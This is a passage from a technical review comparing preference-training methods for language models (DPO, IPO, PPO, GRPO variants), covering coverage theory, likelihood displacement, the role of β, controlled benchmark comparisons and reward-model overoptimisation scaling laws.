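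Yang and colleagues present a theorem that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this condition holds. The "only if" part looks doubtful. To prove it, they raise the chosen response's probability slightly above its value under the RLHF optimum and observe that the DPO loss falls. The loss does fall if every label on the pair favours the same response. But under the Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of 1, 27% of the labels favour the other response, and the loss on those labels rises. With labels in these proportions, the DPO loss is lowest when δ has risen by exactly 10, as in RLHF. If every label favoured the same response, the same argument would also show that the methods differ on pairs that meet the condition. DPO and RLHF therefore seem to share an optimum whether or not the condition holds, and the condition seems to determine whether that optimum ranks the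 pair correctly.

Their practical warning still holds. Any policy with δ between δ_ref and zero has a lower DPO loss on the pair than the reference model, but still prefers the rejected response. They add that weak gradients can trap the policy in this region. The gradient weight on a pair starts at 0.5 whatever the reference model prefers. If δ_ref is −12, the weight is still 0.23 when δ reaches zero, which is not a serious obstacle. If δ_ref is −50, it has dropped to 0.007. Yang and colleagues' remedy, constrained preference optimisation, adds a term that rewards a positive δ directly. This changes the RLHF objective, so it gives a different optimum instead of restoring the old one.

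### Coverage

When the data don't cover some responses, many policies fit the data equally well, so two methods with the same set of optima can still choose different ones. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) study what the data must cover for each method to come close to the best policy under the judges' true reward. They assume that the true reward is bounded, preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reference model generated the responses.

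Global coverage means that for every policy π,

max π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

where the maximum runs over all prompts and responses. No policy, however strange, may write any response more than C times as often as the reference model does. Local coverage requires a bound of this kind only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

DPO can fail without global coverage. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the reference model writes only the first two. If DPO learns implicit rewards for these two that are each 0.01 too low, the gap between them is still correct, so the loss is as low as at the true optimum. But at a β of 0.1, this error multiplies the probability of each by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third response. Because the reference model never writes that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's score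 on the RLHF objective is minus infinity. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO.

If the reward learned in RLHF stays between −R′ and R′, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R′/β, because beyond that the KL penalty would exceed any possible gain in reward. Local coverage, meaning coverage of the policies within that divergence, is therefore enough for RLHF. For both methods, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of order C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses and C is the coverage constant, which is global for DPO and local for RLHF.

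A language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so the infinite penalty doesn't occur in practice. If the reference model gave the third response a probability of 10^(−20), moving 9.5% of the policy's probability there would add about 4.2 to the KL divergence and 0.42 to the penalty. The bound for DPO is still useless, because C is at least 10^470. There are roughly 10^470 texts of 100 tokens, so at least one must have a probability of 10^(−470) or less under the reference model. The premises for RLHF are more realistic, since developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. But the local constant can also be very large, because it can grow exponentially with the KL divergence, as Song and colleagues note. The theorem also assumes that the second stage finds the exact optimum, which PPO doesn't guarantee.

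Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, restate the result in a more memorable and stronger form. Their global coverage condition requires, for every policy π, a bound on the average of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over that policy's responses, where μ is the distribution that produced the data. Their partial coverage condition requires this bound only for the optimal policy π*. They state that DPO and IPO need global coverage, while PPO needs only partial coverage. Song and colleagues did not prove this claim about PPO. They conjecture that covering π* alone is not enough for RLHF, because a policy can stay within a modest KL divergence of the reference model and still produce some responses vastly more often than that model does. Raheja and Pochhi attribute the advantage of online methods to exploration of uncovered regions. Exploration does let the policy reach new responses, but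 a reward model trained on the old data may score them inaccurately.

Song and colleagues tested their explanation by adding a KL penalty, computed on the policy's own samples, to ordinary DPO. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. The new samples had no preference labels, so at least part of DPO's weakness on this task came from poor control over responses outside the data.

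### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so −4 for the chosen response and −9 for the rejected one give the same loss as +2 and −3 in the earlier example. With a log-ratio of −4, the policy is about 55 times less likely than the reference model to write the chosen response.

Several groups had noticed chosen responses becoming less likely during training. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement and showed that it can do serious harm. They define it as the average log-probability of the chosen responses falling along with the training loss. It is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

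Their simplest experiment used one prompt and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" raised the probabilities of "Maybe", "No" and "Never". When they trained the same model to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

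The cause is how the model represents tokens. The output layer stores a vector for each token and scores the token by multiplying that vector by the model's hidden state. In a simplified one-dimensional example, the vectors are +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training that prefers "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of their difference, −1 − (−2) = +1. A step of +1 changes the scores by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". This raises the score of "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but it also raises the score of "Yes" relative to both.

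Song and colleagues argue that a fall in the preferred response's probability can also be a good sign. In one example, three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1) and start out equally likely. If judges prefer the second to the third, a step along the difference between their features raises the first response's score by ½, leaves the second's unchanged and lowers the third's by ½. The second response's probability falls from 0.33 to 0.31, while the first's rises to 0.51. If the first response is the best of the three, DPO has shifted probability towards a response better than any in its data. The arithmetic is the same as for "Yes", "No" and "Never", and whether the result is good depends on whether the model's representations line up with the judges' preferences. In PPO, the reward model scores "Yes" once the policy starts writing it, a check that offline DPO lacks.

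The effect also occurs outside toy prompts. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. They trace the drop to pairs whose two responses have similar representations in the model. They score this similarity as H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖², where H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and rejected responses. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the drop and worked better than adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses.

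### One-way labels and IPO

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 90% preference implies a reward gap of 2.2, and a 99% preference implies a gap of 4.6. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that a 100% preference implies an infinite gap. Most datasets have a single label per pair, so every preference looks like 100%, even where a second judge would have disagreed. The DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows, so no finite gap minimises it, and β no longer limits how far the policy ends up from the reference model.

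Training a reward model on the same labels also favours wider gaps between its scores. But those scores are finite when training stops, and the next stage balances them, now fixed, against the KL penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the learned reward as an important source of regularisation, which DPO lacks.

IPO (identity preference optimisation), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the reward with a probability. It maximises the chance that the policy's response beats one from a fixed comparison policy, minus β times the KL divergence. As *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, a reward of this kind is an average of preference probabilities, so it can't leave the range from 0 to 1. The loss for one pair is

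( log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] − 1/(2β) )²

With β at 0.1 the target gap is 5. A gap of 5 gives zero loss, and a gap of 20 gives a loss of 225, so training pulls an overgrown gap back. For a prompt with only two responses and many judges, the gaps at the optimum are:

| Share of judges who prefer the first response | DPO gap, β = 0.1 | IPO gap, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
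| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

IPO keeps the gap finite by giving up the RLHF objective, so its optimum differs from that of reward-based training even with perfect data. With one label per pair, its target gap is the same whether the chosen response was slightly or overwhelmingly better, which *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises. The target is also relative to the reference model, so a policy can reach zero loss and still prefer the rejected response. For example, if the reference model has a δ of −12 and the target is 5, the policy ends at −7. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) makes this point more generally.

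IPO doesn't prevent likelihood displacement either. Log-ratios of −4 and −9 give an IPO loss of zero when the target gap is 5. Razin and colleagues saw similar displacement when they repeated their one-token experiments with IPO.

### The two jobs of β

Everything so far concerns where the losses have their minimum. Real runs stop earlier, and β affects where they stop. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, separates two roles of β. Its intended role is to convert a preference into a gap between log-ratios, so that a 73% preference corresponds to a gap of 10 when β is 0.1 and 100 when β is 0.01. As a side effect, β also changes the step size, because it multiplies the gradient, whose size with respect to the gap starts at β/2. With a β ten times smaller, the policy therefore has to move ten times further, in steps that are initially ten times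 smaller.

Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. On the usual reading of β, smaller values should take the policy further from the reference model. The KL divergence per token was 0.54 at a β of 0.01 and 0.83 at 0.002, but at the smallest values the policy hardly moved. He models this by assuming that training effectively stops once the gradient falls below some tolerance τ, at a gap of

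Δ = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1)

When β is at most 2τ, the gradient is too small from the start, and the gap is largest near β = 4.6τ. His experiments suggest that τ is about 0.0006. With that value, the formula gives a gap of 51 at β = 0.1, 275 at β = 0.01 and none at β = 0.001.

The common optimiser AdamW rescales gradients and hides much of this effect, which reappears only at very small β. At the usual value of 0.1, developers are unlikely to reach the dead zone. A more widely relevant consequence is that two runs with different β can have nearly the same loss curve while their KL divergences differ several-fold, because the loss depends only on the product βΔ. A comparison that varies β at one learning rate also changes both the KL penalty and the size of the updates, so its result can't be attributed to a looser penalty alone. Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled loss with the same optimum, in which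 β no longer shrinks the updates.

### Why a reward model can help without adding information

A reward model contains no information about preferences that wasn't already in the pairs it was trained on, and sampling from the policy adds none. Swamy and colleagues ask why reward-based training should then ever do better than training on the pairs directly. They trained Pythia models on a summarisation task, using the DPO loss for both an offline and an online version. The offline version trained on the human pairs. For the online version, they trained a reward model on those same pairs, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and used the best- and worst-scoring ones as a new pair. The online version did better by 10 to 12 percentage points with the same number of gradient steps.

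They then tried to rule out other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, which counts against the idea that extra samples merely make optimisation easier. A round of online training still improved the DPO policy when all the pairs came from one model, which suggests that the advantage doesn't come simply from reward models making better use of varied data. The reward models also predicted held-out preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit rewards did. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found the same ordering for models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

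Their explanation is that judging is often easier than generating. In a maze, a reward model only has to recognise a path that reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while a policy has to output the right direction at every cell. If simpler functions take fewer examples to learn, the preference pairs may be enough to learn the reward model but not the policy. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

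This seems to conflict with the exact correspondence between rewards and policies, but translating between them is much harder in one direction. To choose the next token correctly, a policy needs the quantity

Q(s, a) = log Σ exp r(y)

where the sum runs over every complete response y that begins with the text s followed by the token a. Going from a reward to these values means solving the reinforcement learning problem. Going from a policy to its implicit reward takes only a logarithm. DPO therefore has to learn the hard object directly, even though its loss looks like that of a reward model.

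The evidence for the argument's premises is uneven. For summarisation, judging seems simpler than generating, since a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. Swamy and colleagues predicted that the online advantage would disappear where judging is no easier than generating. It shrank to about one point with two-word summaries, and disappeared when the reward was word overlap with a human-written summary, which a judge can compute only by knowing that summary.

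These tests are consistent with the explanation but don't rule out others. The coverage theory also predicts a smaller gap for two-word summaries, because there are far fewer possible responses to cover. Swamy and colleagues argue that coverage is not the full explanation, because both versions used the same regulariser. But the DPO loss constrains the policy only on the responses it trains on, and in the online version the policy generated those responses itself.

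Research on neural networks offers general support for the premise that a simple judge takes fewer examples to learn, but the premise hasn't been tested directly here. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) confirm that implicit rewards generalise worse than explicit ones, but present evidence against the explanation that the same model must also generate responses. If they are right, the accuracy gap between the two kinds of reward model isn't good evidence for Swamy and colleagues' account, although a reward model could still help the policy for the reasons in that account.

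Their account also predicts that the online advantage would vanish with unlimited data, because enough pairs would determine the generator directly. In their experiments, the advantage stayed roughly constant as they trained on more of the dataset. They infer that summarisation needs far more pairs than the dataset contains, so this prediction remains untested.

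## Controlled comparisons of DPO and PPO

To measure the effect of the algorithm, researchers train copies of one model on the same dataset and change only the algorithm. This is hard with DPO and PPO because switching between them usually also changes the responses that the model learns from.

### PPO ahead in dialogue and code

In early 2024, models trained with DPO led many academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked whether PPO was worse or had been badly tuned. They first trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant responses. On a reward model not used in training, the supervised model scored an average of 0.53, the DPO model 0.61 and the PPO model 0.72. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42% of direct comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and judged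 the rest ties. Iterative DPO, in which the policy wrote the responses and a reward model labelled them, scored 0.68. This closed a little over 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO, but iterative DPO added both a reward model and fresh samples, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

On SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, Xu and colleagues found that DPO's safety rate depended much more on the starting model than PPO's did. Starting from a general-purpose supervised model, DPO produced safe responses 55.4% of the time and PPO 99.5%. Further supervised training on the dataset's safe responses raised DPO's rate to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. PPO reached 99.6% from the same further-trained model and was also more helpful. Removing pairs in which both responses were safe as well raised DPO's rate to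 95.8%, but its helpfulness fell sharply.

The code experiments used test cases as the reward. On APPS, a set of programming problems, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem from Code Llama 34B and counted the problem as solved if any of them worked. The supervised model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems, iterative DPO 34.2% and PPO 44.4%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, PPO did not improve on supervised training (29.4% against 30.0%). On the harder CodeContests set, the supervised model solved 15.2%, PPO 22.4% and iterative DPO 3.2%. Plain DPO solved none because the model had begun to write meaningless fragments.

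The score of zero seems more likely to reflect a failed training run than what DPO can do. Plain DPO was trained here on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, none of them written by the policy. For iterative DPO on APPS, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset whenever all of the model's own attempts failed. On hard problems, the chosen program therefore often came from the dataset and the rejected one from the model, and a policy can lower the loss on such pairs by learning to distinguish their styles.

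PPO also needed tuning to outperform iterative DPO on APPS. With a batch size of 64 and none of the later improvements, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, about half as many as iterative DPO. Rescaling the advantages within each batch raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy to 44.4%. The corresponding experiments for DPO varied the starting model and the data, so an unsuitable learning rate or β could still explain its collapse on CodeContests. In dialogue, the same changes to PPO raised its score only from 0.706 to 0.718, so PPO's lead there depends less on tuning. However, the judges were a reward model and GPT-4, and GPT-4's bias towards long answers could account for part of the lead.

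### Does better data matter more?

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found much smaller margins. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and averaged scores on 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, code, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. For each of five preference datasets, they trained one model with DPO and another with PPO. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs as DPO and took the prompts for PPO training from the same dataset. The supervised model they started from averaged 56.8.

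| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on a website) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (human labels) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF (human labels) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (synthetic) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average, a difference Ivison and colleagues report as statistically significant at the 5% level. PPO led by 2.9 points on code and 1.3 on reasoning but trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. It also led by 2.3 points on safety, but nearly all of that lead comes from the Chatbot Arena dataset, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. On that dataset, DPO's safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 and PPO's to 79.4. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within 0.7 points of each other.

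People often cite this paper for the claim that better data matters more than the choice of algorithm. Raheja and Pochhi attribute an 8% improvement to better data and 2.5% to using PPO instead of DPO. These figures are not comparable. The 8 points are the best models' gain over the supervised model in instruction following and truthfulness, so they include the benefit of doing any preference training. The 2.5 points are PPO's largest lead over DPO in mathematics.

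Comparing overall averages is fairer. With DPO, the five datasets in the table range from 54.7 to 61.0, a spread of 6.3 points, while PPO's lead on any one dataset is at most 1.2 points. Ivison and colleagues tested 14 datasets with DPO, and the worst scored 51.5. The claim therefore holds for a developer who might otherwise choose a poor dataset, but it is less clear for one who already has a good dataset. UltraFeedback rates separate aspects of each response as well as its overall quality, and using the separate ratings raised DPO's score from 60.3 to 61.0, a gain equal to PPO's average lead of 0.7 points.

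Raheja and Pochhi also cite the study as showing that DPO can match PPO when the data is good. But in the table, PPO's lead over DPO is as large on UltraFeedback, the best dataset, as on any other.

Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3 8B, where DPO scored 64.1 and PPO scored 64.9, or 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They write that DPO did better here, which contradicts their results. When they added mathematics and code prompts to the PPO run with the larger reward model, the score fell by 6.9 points to 58.9, below the supervised model's 61.3. This drop was about four times the 1.7 points by which PPO with that reward model had beaten DPO.

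The study gives one score for each combination of dataset and algorithm, with no spread across repeated runs, so the smaller differences could be noise. Most of its benchmarks also test knowledge or problem-solving rather than which response people prefer. The exception is AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares responses.

### Fresh samples with the same loss

Neither study separates the effect of the loss function from the effect of the source of the responses. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) separates them by using the IPO loss for both offline and online training. The offline version trained on stored pairs of responses, and the online version trained on pairs that the current policy had just generated.

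Tang and colleagues trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters, relabelled four public datasets with it, and treated its labels as correct. They trained the offline policy directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online version, they trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs and used it to label the policy's new responses. Most policies had 770 million parameters. They compared the two versions at equal KL divergence from the supervised model, so that neither could win just by moving further from it. They tried several learning rates and values of β for the offline version but only one configuration for the online version, which, if anything, favours offline training.

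Online training still did better at most KL levels and reached a higher peak on every dataset. The lead was clearest for summarisation and helpfulness, and smaller for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Tang and colleagues then tested possible reasons for the lead.

One possible explanation for the gap between online and offline training is that online training uses a wider range of responses. To test this, researchers saved every pair from an online run and trained a new offline policy on the same pairs in random order. This barely helped on three of the four datasets, so the wider range alone can't explain the gap. In the original order, each pair resembles what the policy is generating when it trains on that pair, and shuffling destroys this match. A little shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the responses can be slightly out of date.

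*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) makes that delay adjustable. In its semi-online DPO, the copy of the model that generates responses receives the latest weights every *s* training steps. Setting *s* to 1 gives fully online DPO, while a large *s* approaches iterative DPO. PPO has the same kind of delay when it makes several updates per batch.

Training on better responses did not close the gap between offline and online methods. Tang and colleagues built an offline dataset from the responses of the final online policy, which was far stronger than the supervised model, but the policy they trained on this dataset hardly improved on its starting point. Datasets worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the supervised model. Developers who buy or download high-quality pairs for DPO may therefore gain less than the quality of the responses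 suggests if their own model would never have written anything like them.

When used as a classifier on the stored pairs, the offline policy was right 60% to 70% of the time, while the online policy did no better than chance. The online policy still wrote better responses, so a DPO-style model's accuracy on such pairs is a poor guide to how well it will write.

Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the better response of each pair. Online training still outperformed offline training on most datasets, but shuffled online data now worked about as well as fresh samples. The order of the pairs seems to matter mainly for losses that also lower the probability of a rejected response. The gap between online and offline training shrank slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters, but it did not close.

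These experiments measure the effect of fresh samples while keeping the loss fixed. They leave out PPO, which has no natural offline version, and they replace human judges with a single consistent model from the same family as the policies. Together with Xu and colleagues' results for iterative DPO, they suggest that much of PPO's lead in dialogue comes from its fresh samples. It is harder to say how much PPO's loss adds, because measuring this requires online DPO and PPO runs with the same reward model and equally fresh responses.

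### Rankings that change with model size

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, widened the comparison to eight algorithms and four model sizes, with about 240 training runs in a single codebase. The algorithms are supervised fine-tuning, DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and three versions of GRPO. Li's software includes PPO, but the comparison leaves it out, so the study provides only indirect evidence about PPO, through the related algorithm GRPO.

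All runs start from Qwen 2.5 Instruct models and train on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems with 7,473 training questions. The preference pairs come from the models' own answers, supervised fine-tuning uses the reference solutions, and GRPO samples four answers per question. Every method uses the same learning rate. Li tested the models on 1,319 further problems and counted an answer as correct only if it also followed the prescribed format. The table gives the percentage correct. SGRPO is the version of GRPO that computes its loss token by token.

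| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points. The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.6 points for both, so the gap is far too large to come from seed variation. At 0.5 billion parameters, however, SGRPO was slightly behind. Li attributes this to the larger model solving enough problems by itself to have something to learn from. The two methods differed in more than their loss, since SGRPO trained on fresh answers with no KL penalty and used about eight times as much GPU time as DPO. Li did not run SGRPO on the two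 larger models, so it is unknown whether its lead persists there.

The other two GRPO versions did badly. GSPO reached 39.6% at 1.5 billion parameters. CISPO scored 5.2%, far below the untrained model's score, and its KL estimate was no longer a valid number. The CISPO result is probably due to a fault in the set-up, as MiniMax's developers had trained a much larger model successfully with CISPO.

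The most striking result is that the ranking of the offline methods nearly reversed with scale. At 1.5 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning came first, followed by IPO, KTO, DPO and SimPO. At 7 billion, SimPO came first, followed by DPO, IPO, KTO and supervised fine-tuning. Li calls this a complete inversion, although IPO and KTO kept their relative order.

Part of the inversion comes from answer formatting. When Li scored the answers with a more flexible rule for finding the final number, the 7-billion-parameter DPO model led with 85.0%, ahead of IPO (83.1%), KTO (82.5%), SimPO (81.0%) and supervised fine-tuning (80.3%). The order at 1.5 billion parameters is the same under either rule. With the flexible rule, DPO therefore still rises and supervised fine-tuning still falls as the model grows, but SimPO climbs only from last place to fourth.

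The 7-billion-parameter runs also differ from the others because they used LoRA, which saves memory by training small added matrices instead of all the weights. To see whether this caused the inversion, Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways and found little difference. This is weak evidence because that model's scores mostly reflect formatting. Before any training, it scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one. Li had no 7-billion-parameter runs with full fine-tuning, so model size is more likely than LoRA to be the cause, but this has not been established.

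A bug in how the program shuffled the training data also made nearly all repeated runs of the supervised and preference methods identical. Li found and fixed the bug, then reran the 1.5-billion-parameter models with three seeds and the 3-billion-parameter models with one or two. The methods ranked in the same order, but DPO's score at 1.5 billion parameters fell from 51.2% to 49.1% and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%. The 7-billion-parameter scores predate the fix, so each is effectively from a single run. With 1,319 test problems, a score near 84% has a standard error of about 1 point from the choice of problems alone. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO is therefore weak evidence that it is better, but DPO's 7-point lead over supervised fine-tuning is stronger evidence.

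### Twenty versions of the DPO loss

Li also compared vanilla DPO with 19 of its variants, running each five times at 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. ORPO scored highest, with 53.9% against 49.8% for DPO (p = 0.013). At the usual 5% threshold, about one of 19 comparisons would look significant by chance even if no variant differed from DPO. Li applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and here requires p to be below 0.0026. Neither ORPO nor any other variant that scored above DPO was significantly better after this correction.

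The only remaining difference is that SimPO scores 38.2%, 11.5 points below DPO. This contrasts oddly with Raheja and Pochhi's recommendation of SimPO as the default, which is based on results collected from separate papers.

SimPO's settings may explain much of the contrast. Li used a β of 0.1 and a margin γ of 0.5, so the chosen response meets the margin only when its average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected one's by 5, which makes its tokens about 150 times as probable. With a γ of 1 and the β of 10 that SimPO's developers preferred in some settings, the required gap is 0.1. Although Li describes the settings for the variants as published defaults, the result is good evidence only against SimPO with a β of 0.1 and provides little evidence about SimPO with a suitable β.

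The data are too noisy to support Li's conclusion that changes to the loss are worth about 1 point and that developers can safely use plain DPO. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across the five runs, which gives its mean a standard error of about 1 point. If a variant fluctuated as much as DPO, it would have to beat DPO by about 6 points to pass the corrected threshold, so Li's claim of an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference can't be right. ORPO's 4-point lead could be real, but the experiment would probably miss it.

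The repetitions may not be independent, either. Li reports that 12 of the 20 methods finished with exactly the same loss in all five runs, which the shuffling bug would produce, yet every method shows a spread in accuracy. Li doesn't explain how both can be true. I would treat the study's ranking of the variants as a list of candidates for a larger test.

### The same models on other tasks

Li also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. The gap between the best and worst of five methods was 0.5 points on MATH, compared with 19.3 on GSM8K. SimPO rose from last place to second and SGRPO fell from first to fourth, but these changes in rank mean very little because the standard error of a single MATH score is about 0.6 points.

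On three benchmarks of general reasoning, the trained models averaged between 59.0% and 59.5%, and the untrained model averaged 59.3%. At 7 billion parameters, the methods again differed by less than a percentage point. Li infers that the choice of algorithm is irrelevant outside the training distribution. The results better fit a narrower reading, that a short run on school mathematics barely changed these other abilities and so left little effect to compare across algorithms. Preference training for an assistant usually covers a much wider range of prompts, and differences between methods could show up there.

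None of Li's tests uses a person or an AI judge to compare two responses. SGRPO's large lead at 1.5 billion parameters therefore applies to mathematics problems with a checkable answer, and a developer can't infer from it which algorithm would produce better explanations or more tactful refusals.

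## Measurements of overoptimisation and of scaling

Enough optimisation against a learned reward will produce responses that score higher than they should. To measure when this starts to make responses worse, researchers need a better judge than the reward model. Paying people to judge samples from every stage of many runs would cost too much.

### Gold and proxy rewards

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human judges. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used them to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

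They optimised with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses and the developer keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n does not change the policy's weights, but the selected responses follow a different distribution, whose KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

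Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's average gold score to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises with distance, and β how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. The best-of-n curve has a slope of α − 2βd, so it peaks where d = α/(2β).

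| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |
| KL divergence there, relative to the peak | 4 times | 7.4 times |

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gain would fall to zero at a KL divergence of 25, but that would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, so best-of-n doesn't get that far in practice. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, because each update starts from the previous policy. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

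Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000. Its predictions held, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small distances.

Random error in the proxy doesn't explain the fall in gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, each extra point of proxy score would add half a point of gold score, however far optimisation went. For the gold score to fall, the proxy has to be less accurate on the responses that optimisation finds than on those it was trained on. Gao and colleagues think this accounts for most of β.

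### What moves the peak

Overoptimisation decreased as the proxy reward model grew, with β falling smoothly. More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the proxies did little better than chance. Quadrupling the data made a substantial difference, but four passes over the same data were no better than one.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from the same reward model, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, in that runs with and without it had about the same gold score at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend heavily on their settings.

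PPO also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so two algorithms at equal KL divergence may have optimised by different amounts. This objection also applies to Tang and colleagues' comparison of online and offline training, but less strongly, because both versions used the same loss.

The gold scores in these experiments come from a model with the same architecture as the proxies, and its labels contain no noise. The experiments don't measure any difference between what the gold model scores highly and what people want.

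Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. They model the rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of m such draws lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and a KL budget of K is enough to pick the best of about e^K samples, so whichever of these limits is lower caps the gain. The consequence for data budgets is discouraging. Going from 1,000 to a million comparisons doubles log M, which raises the limit by only about 41%.

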